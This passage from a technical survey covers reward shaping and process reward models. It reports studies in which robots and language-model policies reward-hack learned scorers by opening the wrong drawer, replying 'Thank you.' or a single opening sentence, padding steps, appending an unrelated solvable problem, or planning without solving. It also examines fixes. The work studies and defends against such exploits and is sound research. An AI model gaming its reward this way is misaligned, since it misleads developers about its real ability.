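The obvious way to turn a progress score $\Phi$ into a reward is to pay the change in it, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This differs from potential-based shaping only by a missing $\gamma$. Tan and colleagues work out the discounted sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

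The first term is fixed, but the second gives the robot a small reward for every step it spends in a high-scoring state. They conclude that the robot will seek out such a state and stay there. This follows when finishing is risky, but not from the algebra alone, since the finished task has the highest score of all. Suppose a robot holds a peg over a hole, at a score of 0.9. If it tries to insert the peg, it either succeeds and the score rises to 1, or it drops the peg out of reach and the score falls to 0. Holding still earns nothing further, and trying earns 0.1 or loses 0.9, so the robot should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. An extra reward of 1 for success lowers this threshold to 45%. With that reward and proper potential-based shaping, any chance of success makes it worth trying.

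Jeon and colleagues trained their humanoid on the same undiscounted difference. Their discount factor was 0.99, so the second term is equivalent to a direct posture reward at about a hundredth of the weight, which may partly explain why changing the weight had so little effect.

The missing discount seems to matter more on real robots. When Tan and colleagues removed the potential-based form from their system, success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. Over eight real tasks, the full system had a success rate of 95.2%, against 68.0% for a system rewarded only for the outcome. The two systems also used different learning algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In simulation their final success rates were almost the same, 81.0% and 79.9%, but with progress rewards the robot needed 395 attempts instead of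 560 to reach most of its final success rate.

The guarantee has a weakness here because the outcome reward comes from the same network. Tan and colleagues count the task as finished once the score reaches 0.95. Shaping preserves the best policy under that reward, so a pose that the network wrongly scores as finished earns as much reward as finishing the task.

A robot could also gain extra reward by going back to an earlier stage and repeating it, if the score did not fall when it lost progress. *Event2Reward* (2026), which uses the discounted form, requires the score to fall whenever the robot loses something it had achieved. *DenseReward* (2026) shows a real robot's score dropping after a missed grasp or a collision and rising again when the robot recovers. *APEX* (2026), which studies humanoids climbing onto high platforms, instead rewards a step only if it beats the best progress so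 far in the attempt. Repeating a stage then earns nothing, but small and large advances earn the same reward, so the method could in principle favor advancing in many small steps.

Researchers often test a progress score by checking whether it puts the frames of a successful demonstration in the right order. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time passes this test, whatever the robot is doing. They tested 27 scoring methods on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases where the robot made the right motion without effect, or achieved something and then lost it. The best final scores were good enough to pick out successful attempts, but the step-by-step scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than they followed the state of the task. None of the methods gave a warning when the camera could not see what mattered, which is how the hovering hand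 fooled the human raters.

### The right movement on the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The share of attempts that opened the middle drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share that wrongly opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same arm on the simulator's own record of task completion, only the success rate clearly increased.

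They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer would look good on success rate alone, and it would also pass the usual test of a reward model. It scored a randomly chosen success from the starting policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that got almost nowhere, and these were easier to tell from successes.

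Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that holds the new policy close to the old one. Ideally, such training multiplies the probability of each of the old policy's attempts by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the attempt's score and a larger $\beta$ means gentler training. Under gentle training, a kind of attempt becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, so both kinds should increase. If every attempt had exactly the average score for its kind, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. Wrong-drawer failures would increase despite scoring slightly below successes, because Robometer scores them well above attempts in which the robot does little.

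Because success rose, this would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, unless opening the wrong drawer counts against the robot, as an owner who asked for the middle drawer might well think it should.

Designers can use the same rule as a test before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label them, and check whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. The test was right in all nine training studies that Luo and colleagues checked, and seven of those results were predicted in advance. In a stacking task with three arrangements, it correctly identified the only one in which training on Robometer would make the arm stack the wrong block more often. The rate of wrong-block stacking in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%.

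Their repair, shown in the last row of the table, is to return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position at the end of each simulated attempt, then score the new pictures. The upper drawer goes back to its partly open starting position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. Under this reward, wrong-drawer failures by the starting policy averaged 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. Giving no reward whenever another object moved did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back. When a robot trains entirely in the real world, a person can still label the few hundred attempts for the advance test, but a reward that fails the test must be corrected another way.

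## Language models rewarded for each step of a mathematical solution

A process reward model reads a mathematics problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, much as Robometer scores a robot's progress from video. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the main uses of these scores as checking individual steps, choosing the best of several solutions, guiding a search through partial solutions, and rewarding a language model during reinforcement learning. The scores have worked well for choosing between solutions already written, but using them as rewards has led some language models to write elaborate nonsense, blank lines, or only a harmless opening sentence.

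### Building a process reward model

To reward each step, the developer first has to divide solutions into steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to start a new line for each step.

To label each step, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed people a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the model's first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

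Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers mark each step of a solution as positive (correct and makes progress towards the solution), neutral (correct and reasonable but makes no progress) or negative (anything else). The team collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the labels came from solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels were more useful for training it. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

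Hiring people to label each step is expensive, so other builders estimate the labels by sampling. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method in which a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of those continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight continuations from step 3 succeed, but only one out of eight from step 4, then step 3 scores 0.75 and step 4 scores 0.125, which suggests a mistake in step 4.

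This method needs the right answer but no human labellers. It estimates the chance of eventual success, which is slightly different from whether a step is correct. A blunder that the model usually notices and corrects gets a high score, while a sound step in a very hard problem gets a low one. This difference matters a good deal once a policy trains on the scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that estimate the chance of success and for models that judge correctness.

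The reward model itself is usually a language model with further training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes its output as

$$q_\psi(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{1:t}),$$

where *x* is the problem, $z_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, and $\psi$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the recorded labels.

To compare whole solutions, the builder must combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the product is the probability that every step is correct. This method slightly favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while forty give 0.45. They also tried using the lowest step score instead, and tried both methods with neutral steps counted as good and as bad. The four combinations selected a correct solution for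 between 77.4% and 78.2% of their test problems, so the choice made little difference to selecting solutions.

### Early comparisons of step and outcome feedback

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison, using a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people check the solutions with right answers to count how many contained at least one wrong step.

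One version of the model was trained by outcome. It wrote many solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions to a test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model helped select one. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
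|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

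Outcome training produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, while using only one to four human-supplied tokens per problem instead of hundreds. It also produced more bad reasoning. One solution correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then stated that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied the two numbers to get the right answer of 12.

Uesato and colleagues found that using a process reward model instead of an outcome reward model made little difference, probably because the outcome model had more or less learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

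Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their model, built on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems. The solution with the highest process score was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

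The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They found that training on step labels again gave better results, by a margin that grew with the amount of data. They think this explains why Uesato and colleagues, who had only 1,560 labelled solutions, saw so little difference.

Even so, the process reward model made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. The reward model missed the error in a solution that counted only one of those two balls and answered 1/6.

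### From choosing solutions to training on the scores

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores. This is an important limit on their result, because choosing solutions from a pool is much less likely to exploit the scorer's errors than training is.

If a policy writes a certain kind of solution with probability *p*, the highest-scoring of *N* attempts will be of that kind with probability at most *Np*. If one text in a billion is gibberish that the scorer rates highly, then even with 1,860 attempts per problem, such gibberish will be chosen on at most about two problems in a million. Ordinary mistakes that look convincing are more common, and a larger pool gives them more chances to be chosen. On their easiest problems, Lightman and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the pool grew, while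 the process reward model's did not.

Training has no such ceiling. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, the policy writes a group of answers to the same problem. The *i*-th answer, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, then repeats the process with new answers. A trick that scores well can therefore go from a rarity to nearly everything the policy writes. The division also magnifies small differences: a lone answer that beats three equal rivals by 0.01 gets the same advantage as one that beats them by 0.5.

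Training on step scores did not go wrong in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, as the table shows, but their method optimized the scores less aggressively. At each step, the policy proposed 96 candidates and the process reward model picked one. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions, running only five rounds and keeping the best. Each search continued until the policy gave a final answer or reached fifteen steps, so the policy could not score well by stopping after a safe first sentence.

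The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards at a larger scale and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model trained to reason at length, gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the work.

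DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against tests, and added a reward for the right format. One version of the model, trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek still reports that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions and helping to guide a search, and says its own failure with them does not show that the approach cannot work.

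The word "inevitably" is stronger than the evidence in the report, which gives no figures for the failed attempts. But the worry is widespread, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit regular errors in the scorer without reasoning any better.

### A perfect score for an opening sentence

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when step scores are the only reward. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems and tracked its reward and its accuracy on those same problems during training.

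The experiment used two publicly available process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of eventual success, so its score for the last step was the reward for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first mistake, so its lowest step score was the reward.

With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered every one with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

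When the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can lower the reward but never raise it, unless the scorer revises its scores for earlier steps. An honest attempt at a hard problem might have nine steps scored at 0.95 and one at 0.3, for a reward of 0.3. The opening sentence alone might get 0.99, because it contains no mistake.

Lightman and colleagues would have labelled it a neutral step. Counting neutral steps as good did no harm when they were choosing among finished solutions, because even a solution with many neutral steps had to end in an answer. But they met a mild form of the problem while collecting data, when their labellers at first extended solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress.

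The same sentence would probably earn much less from the Skywork scorer, which predicts whether a solution will succeed. Announcing a solution hardly changes the chance of reaching one, and that chance is low for a small model on an AIME problem. To raise this score, the policy has to write something that looks likely to lead to a correct answer. The difference between judging correctness and predicting success may explain why one policy wrote almost nothing and the other wrote at length.

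### Separating style from content

Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the Skywork policy's gain came from the way it wrote. They took its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, rewording should have had little effect on them.

The untrained policy had a mean score of 0.246 on these problems. The trained policy scored 0.641, but its reworded solutions scored only 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

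$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Rewording does not usually have such a large effect. In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rewording changed most scores by less than 0.1, and the Skywork model's scores fell by 0.02 on average. That test used a larger Skywork model, with 7 billion parameters, so it is not an exact control. The smaller model may be more sensitive to wording in general.

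The other 57% of the gain should not be counted as better reasoning either, because it shows only that the scorer still rated the new solutions higher after rewording. Those solutions may contain more calculation or more decisive-sounding claims and still be wrong. Some features of style, such as the order and number of steps, could also survive rewording. The 43% is therefore an estimate of how much of the gain depended on wording, and the share that came from reward hacking could well be higher.

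### Was the policy just too small?

The accuracy below 4% is the weakest evidence in the experiment, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size and Tiwari and colleagues do not report a comparison run with rewards for right answers. DeepSeek found that models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on AIME even when rewarded for right answers, although it later raised a different 7-billion-parameter model to 22.3%. Even a scorer that made no errors might have left the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with accuracy this low.

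The other two results are harder to explain by the policy's lack of ability. A policy that cannot solve a problem can still try, and a good scorer would not give its highest score to a refusal to begin. Lack of ability also does not explain why rewording removes so much of the reward. Both results would count against the scorers even if the policy had no chance of solving an AIME problem.

Gadetsky and colleagues saw similar collapses with larger policies on easier problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the harder part of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. When they rewarded it for right answers, it reached 74.1% on a 500-problem test, so it was able to solve such problems. They also trained it on step scores alone, using PURE, which bases the reward on roughly the lowest step score. When the scorer had been trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, the model collapsed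 after about 30 rounds of training and began to write empty or extremely short responses.

They then tried a scorer trained without human labels, using the probabilities that a general language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. This time Qwen2.5-7B trained for about 100 rounds before it learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, it wrote that 2*n* − 7 must be 3 or −3 and stopped without solving for *n*. The scorer gave this 0.99, and gave the model's other unfinished solutions between 0.94 and 0.99.

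To find out why the two scorers failed differently, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another scorer with the ordinary method, but on labels generated by their unsupervised scorer. The policy now wrote complete solutions instead of empty answers, but crammed each one into a single long step. Which trick earned a high reward seems to have depended largely on the pattern of labels and less on how the scorer was trained.

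However, two policies that had already specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the unsupervised scores for all 532 rounds without any sign of reward hacking. The larger one reached 82.9% on the 500-problem test, compared with 80.1% when trained on right answers. With the scorer trained on human labels, the same policy had collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds. This is an exception to DeepSeek's claim, at least for a training run of that length, but Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully worked out why these policies did not collapse.

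### Extra problems, extra steps and a single step

How a designer turns step judgments into a reward can create further loopholes. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models that write a judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They used these models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which marked each step with tags, and compared several rules for calculating the reward. Three kinds of reward hacking appeared.

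The simplest rule gives a reward of 1 if the answer is judged correct and 0 otherwise. With no check on the format of the response, the policy learned to attempt the set problem and then add a different problem that it could solve. One problem was to find how many minutes a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The right answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, a walking speed it had found on the way, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The matrix calculation was correct, and the response received a reward of 1.

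This rule invites the trick because the reward depends on one verdict about the whole response, and nothing ensures that the verdict concerns the problem that was set. The reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. An outcome reward model collapsed too, after about 400 steps, so judging individual steps was not the cause. But it was no protection either. (Once Rahman and colleagues required a single answer with nothing after it, the same kind of reward worked well.)

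Another rule gives credit for the share of correct steps. If the reward model accepts *k* of the *n* steps, and *y* is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

This rule rewards padding. Suppose the reward model rejects three steps of a 19-step solution. The first term is then 0.4 × 16/19, or about 0.34. If the policy adds 20 trivial steps that the reward model accepts, the term rises to 0.4 × 36/39, or about 0.37. This small gain can matter because GRPO compares answers to the same problem. If all the answers get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of accepted steps, and dividing by the standard deviation turns a small lead into a large advantage.

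Rahman and colleagues show a problem about number bases that the policy solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. The longer solution had separate steps for explaining the notation and for stating what came next. Both solutions reached the right answer, so here the padding only added length. But overall, this rule produced the lowest test accuracy of the four they compared.

Padding also appeared under a rule that gave credit only to the accepted steps of a successful solution and blame only to the rejected steps of a failed one. As solutions grew longer, the reward model had trouble judging them and rejected only a few steps, so the rule no longer had much effect.

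The third kind of hacking came from a rule that divides the reward by the number of steps. In a solution with *K* steps, each accepted step earns 1/*K* and each rejected step earns −1/*K*. The words in a step receive credit for that step and all later ones, and this credit makes up a fifth of the training signal. Ignoring the adjustment for the average, the first step of a perfect ten-step solution gets a credit of 1 and the last gets 0.1, for a mean of 0.55. If the policy puts the same solution inside one pair of step tags, all of it gets a credit of 1.

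The policy learned to write one-step solutions. The reward model still divided the text into smaller parts and usually marked the first part as correct. Because the rule counted only one step, a solution with a good beginning often earned full step credit even if it contained mistakes later.

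## How step scores are combined, and what checking the answer adds

Rahman and colleagues' last rule divided the reward by the number of steps, but reinforcement learning more often adds the step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this addition is the main reason policies learn to exploit a process reward model. Their method, PURE, scores the whole solution by its worst step.

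*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that developers already score finished solutions by their lowest-scoring step when choosing among them. A good step then cannot make up for a bad one, as it could if the step scores were added.

### Sums and minimums

Suppose a policy answers a problem in six steps. Three of them plan the solution, and the other three try to carry out the plan and fail. With no discounting, the usual return credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. PURE finds the worst step, gives its score to every step up to and including that one, and gives 0 to the steps after it:

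$$G_t = \min(r_t,\dots,r_n)\ \text{ if } t \le w, \qquad G_t = 0\ \text{ if } t > w.$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of step *t*, *n* is the number of steps, and *w* is the position of the worst one.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Planning 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Planning 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Solution 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
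| Solution 2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Solution 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Under the sum rule, the first planning step gets a credit of 1.6, so training reinforces it even though the solution failed. (Training also subtracts a baseline taken from other attempts at the same problem, which this example ignores.) All three solution steps get negative credit. The policy can therefore raise its return by planning without solving. Three planning steps alone add up to 2.1, and ten add up to 7. Under the minimum rule, the first five steps all become less likely, and extra planning doesn't raise the return.

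PURE applies the rule approximately. It replaces each score with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the new scores as usual, so developers can keep their existing training code. A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. At $T = 0.1$, the value that Cheng and colleagues chose, the worst step in the example has 99.3% of the weight, and the credit for the first step comes to −0.596.

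The minimum rule also has a flaw, because it encourages a policy to leave out risky steps. Three planning steps with no solution still score 0.7. If the policy goes on to solve the problem correctly, and the scorer gives each of the three solution steps 0.6 because a calculation is easier to doubt than a plan, the complete solution scores only 0.6. The policy therefore does better to stop after planning. The sum would rank the two correctly, with 3.9 for the complete solution and 2.1 for the plan, but it encourages a policy to add safe steps.

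### Results with and without known answers

Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it to train three policies on about 8,000 problems from MATH. They tested the policies on five sets of competition-level problems. The main policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5% across the five sets before training.

When step scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. Supplying the known answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum rule and no known answers, the policy's reported average was 49.3%, although the five scores listed for it average 48.3%. Either figure is about as good as the 48.3% from training on the known answers to every problem. The policies that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same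 accuracy on MATH-500, the 500-problem test.

However, these averages come from the best version of each policy saved during training. At training step 270, the policy trained on step scores alone began to hack them. Its step reward rose while its share of right answers fell sharply, and something similar happened in every such run. Cheng and colleagues could see the fall because they recorded right answers without training on them. A developer with no answers to check would have seen only the rising reward and had no obvious reason to go back to an earlier version.

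When Cheng and colleagues added the known answers for a tenth of the problems, training under the minimum rule stayed stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. Much of this gain comes from the 2023 AMC, a test of only 40 problems, on which the policy solved nine more than it had with step scores alone. On the other four tests it averaged 46.0%, compared with about 45.3% for either step scores or known answers alone. Combining the two also did best with the two other policies, by two or three percentage points, so the gain is probably real but smaller than the 53.3% average suggests.

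A tenth may not be enough to prevent hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's code and the same proportion of known answers, but trained their own scorer on the same human labels. All three policies still collapsed into empty or very short replies. In one run, the smallest policy collapsed sooner with the known answers than without them.

This may be because an empty reply received more reward than an honest attempt. After the collapse, a reply of two line breaks had a step reward of about 0.65. A right answer adds 1 to the reward, but only on a tenth of the problems, so it adds at most 0.1 on average. If the worst step in an honest attempt typically scores 0.3, the average reward for honest attempts is at most 0.4. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that more known answers, or a larger reward for matching them, might change the result.

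### Plans, giant steps and "Thank you."

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking. In one, the policy discusses how to solve a problem without solving it. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps, each with its own heading, about which trigonometric identities might help, and never calculated anything. Summing step scores, as in the six-step example, encourages this.

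In another case, the policy writes its whole solution as a single step. This happened because one version of PURE subtracted the baseline once for every step. If the other attempts average 0.05 per step, a ten-step solution loses 0.5 and a one-step solution loses 0.05, even if they are equally good. The scorer recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token instead of per step.

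The most common hack under the minimum rule was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The scorer rates each step using only the problem and the text so far. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a solution could still follow it. The same explanation fits the one-sentence reply that Tiwari and colleagues saw receive a perfect score.

Cheng and colleagues consider this last hack inevitable with scorers of this design unless some answers are known. They suggest that scorers that write out a judgment might also help, but Rahman and colleagues' policies exploited loopholes in that kind of scorer too.

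Checking answers does not catch everything either. In one run where some answers were known, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the policy had begun to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker marked correct. Giving these responses no reward helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the measure of repetition could not detect.

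### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Several methods from 2026 use the answer check to limit the influence of step scores. *VeriGate* has the policy answer each problem eight times. If some answers are right and others are wrong, it ignores step scores and trains on correctness alone, using ordinary GRPO. If all eight are wrong, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, so *VeriGate* switches to step scores. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then standardises these credits over all the steps in the eight answers, as GRPO does with rewards.

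The switch happens often. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter policy got every sampled answer wrong on 42% of the MATH problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy did so on 46%.

*VeriGate* proves that the policy gains nothing from a habit that raises all the credits for a problem by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same positive number. This guarantee is narrow. Each step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onward, so a stock phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score raises the first step's credit by 1 in a ten-step answer, but the last step's by only 0.1. The proof does not cover this case, or a trick that appears in only some of the eight answers.

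Switching to the product of step scores only when every answer was wrong prevented most of the damage the product did as the whole reward. On MATH-500, the small policy scored 14.2% with the product as its whole reward, 39.8% when trained on answers alone, 39.6% with the switch, and 41.6% with the full method. The product did little harm to the larger policy, which scored 61.0% with the product alone, 61.7% with answers alone, and 62.3% with the full method. All the tests were in mathematics.

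### Comparing wrong answers with each other

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores on every problem but prevents wrong answers from gaining as a group. The method combines each answer's step scores into one number. It then averages this number over the wrong answers to the same problem and subtracts the average from each wrong answer's score. Right answers keep their full score. Finally, the method multiplies each resulting score by a weight and adds it to the usual advantage for being right or wrong.

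In one case, the policy had to maximise a fraction involving four positive numbers. It assumed that the numbers were all equal, reasoned smoothly from there, and got the wrong answer, 3/4. The solution's combined step score was 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of wrong answers to the problem, reduced its bonus to 0.093.

The subtraction guarantees that the bonuses of the wrong answers to a problem average zero. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, but it probably does change that direction. The identity they rely on holds for all answers together, not for the wrong ones alone. Taking more than half a point off every wrong answer in effect gives right answers an extra reward, which may be why the method works.

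A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 74.9% on MATH-500 with the full method and 67.8% without the subtraction, slightly below the 68.4% from training on answers alone with the same number of attempts. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method did better than the answer-only versions on three of six mathematics tests.

If every answer to a problem is wrong, however, the bonuses and penalties depend only on how the step scores compare. Suppose three honest attempts each score 0.5 and a safe opening sentence scores 0.99. The average is about 0.62, so the sentence gets a bonus of 0.37 and each honest attempt gets a penalty of 0.12.

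### Crediting the part before the first mistake

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the scorer only to locate the first mistake in a wrong answer. They point out that researchers can check how well it does this against clear labels, whereas nobody knows the correct numerical score for a step. A right answer gets a reward of 1. In a wrong answer, the text before the first step that scores below 0.8 gets 0.5, and the rest gets nothing.

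Wrong answers often contain useful steps. In a sample of 3,000 wrong answers, Liu and colleagues found that 88% began with at least one correct step, and that the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. On the 2025 AIME, the policy failed some problems in all 32 attempts, but it solved eight of them at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The continuations also gave it many more tries, which may explain some of these successes.

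The policy soon learned to exploit this rule. It split a long step that contained a mistake into many short ones, which put more of its text before the mistake. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit for the last stretch of the correct part, equal in length to the question. The policy then wrote far fewer steps, and its accuracy improved. This change should also prevent a one-sentence opening from earning credit if it is shorter than the question. A longer run of safe planning could still earn 0.5, but a right answer always earns more.

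The theorem in this work is about how quickly a model learns and does not address reward hacking. It describes a simplified problem in which solutions branch at each of *H* steps and few branches lead to the right answer. Training on answers alone needs at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while giving credit for correct openings needs about *H*. In practice the gains were smaller. Compared with training on answers alone, the average score over eight mathematics tests rose from 33.7% to 35.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 36.6% to 38.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Simply mixing the average step score into the reward made both models worse than training on answers alone.

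### Step scores that cancel out

Potential-based shaping offers a stronger guarantee, and step scores can be converted to a similar form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert almost any extra reward so it leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the reward does not depend on the agent's future actions. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts this work to language models.

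Their simpler method subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its steps. In the six-step example the average is 0.27, so each planning step gets 0.43 and the solution steps get −0.07, −0.87 and −0.37. The adjusted scores add up to 0 for any solution, much as the potentials cancel in potential-based shaping. Three planning steps with no solution get 0 each. The total reward for a solution is therefore the reward for its answer, whatever its step scores. The other method changes the step rewards only as much as needed to keep every wrong solution below the right ones.

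Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. Each step already had a label of 1 for good or −1 for poor. When they added these labels to the reward for a right answer, 3.2% of the solutions were wrong but had the highest reward for their question. Both methods reduced this to zero. The results show that the rewards rank the solutions properly, but the researchers did not train a policy on these rewards.

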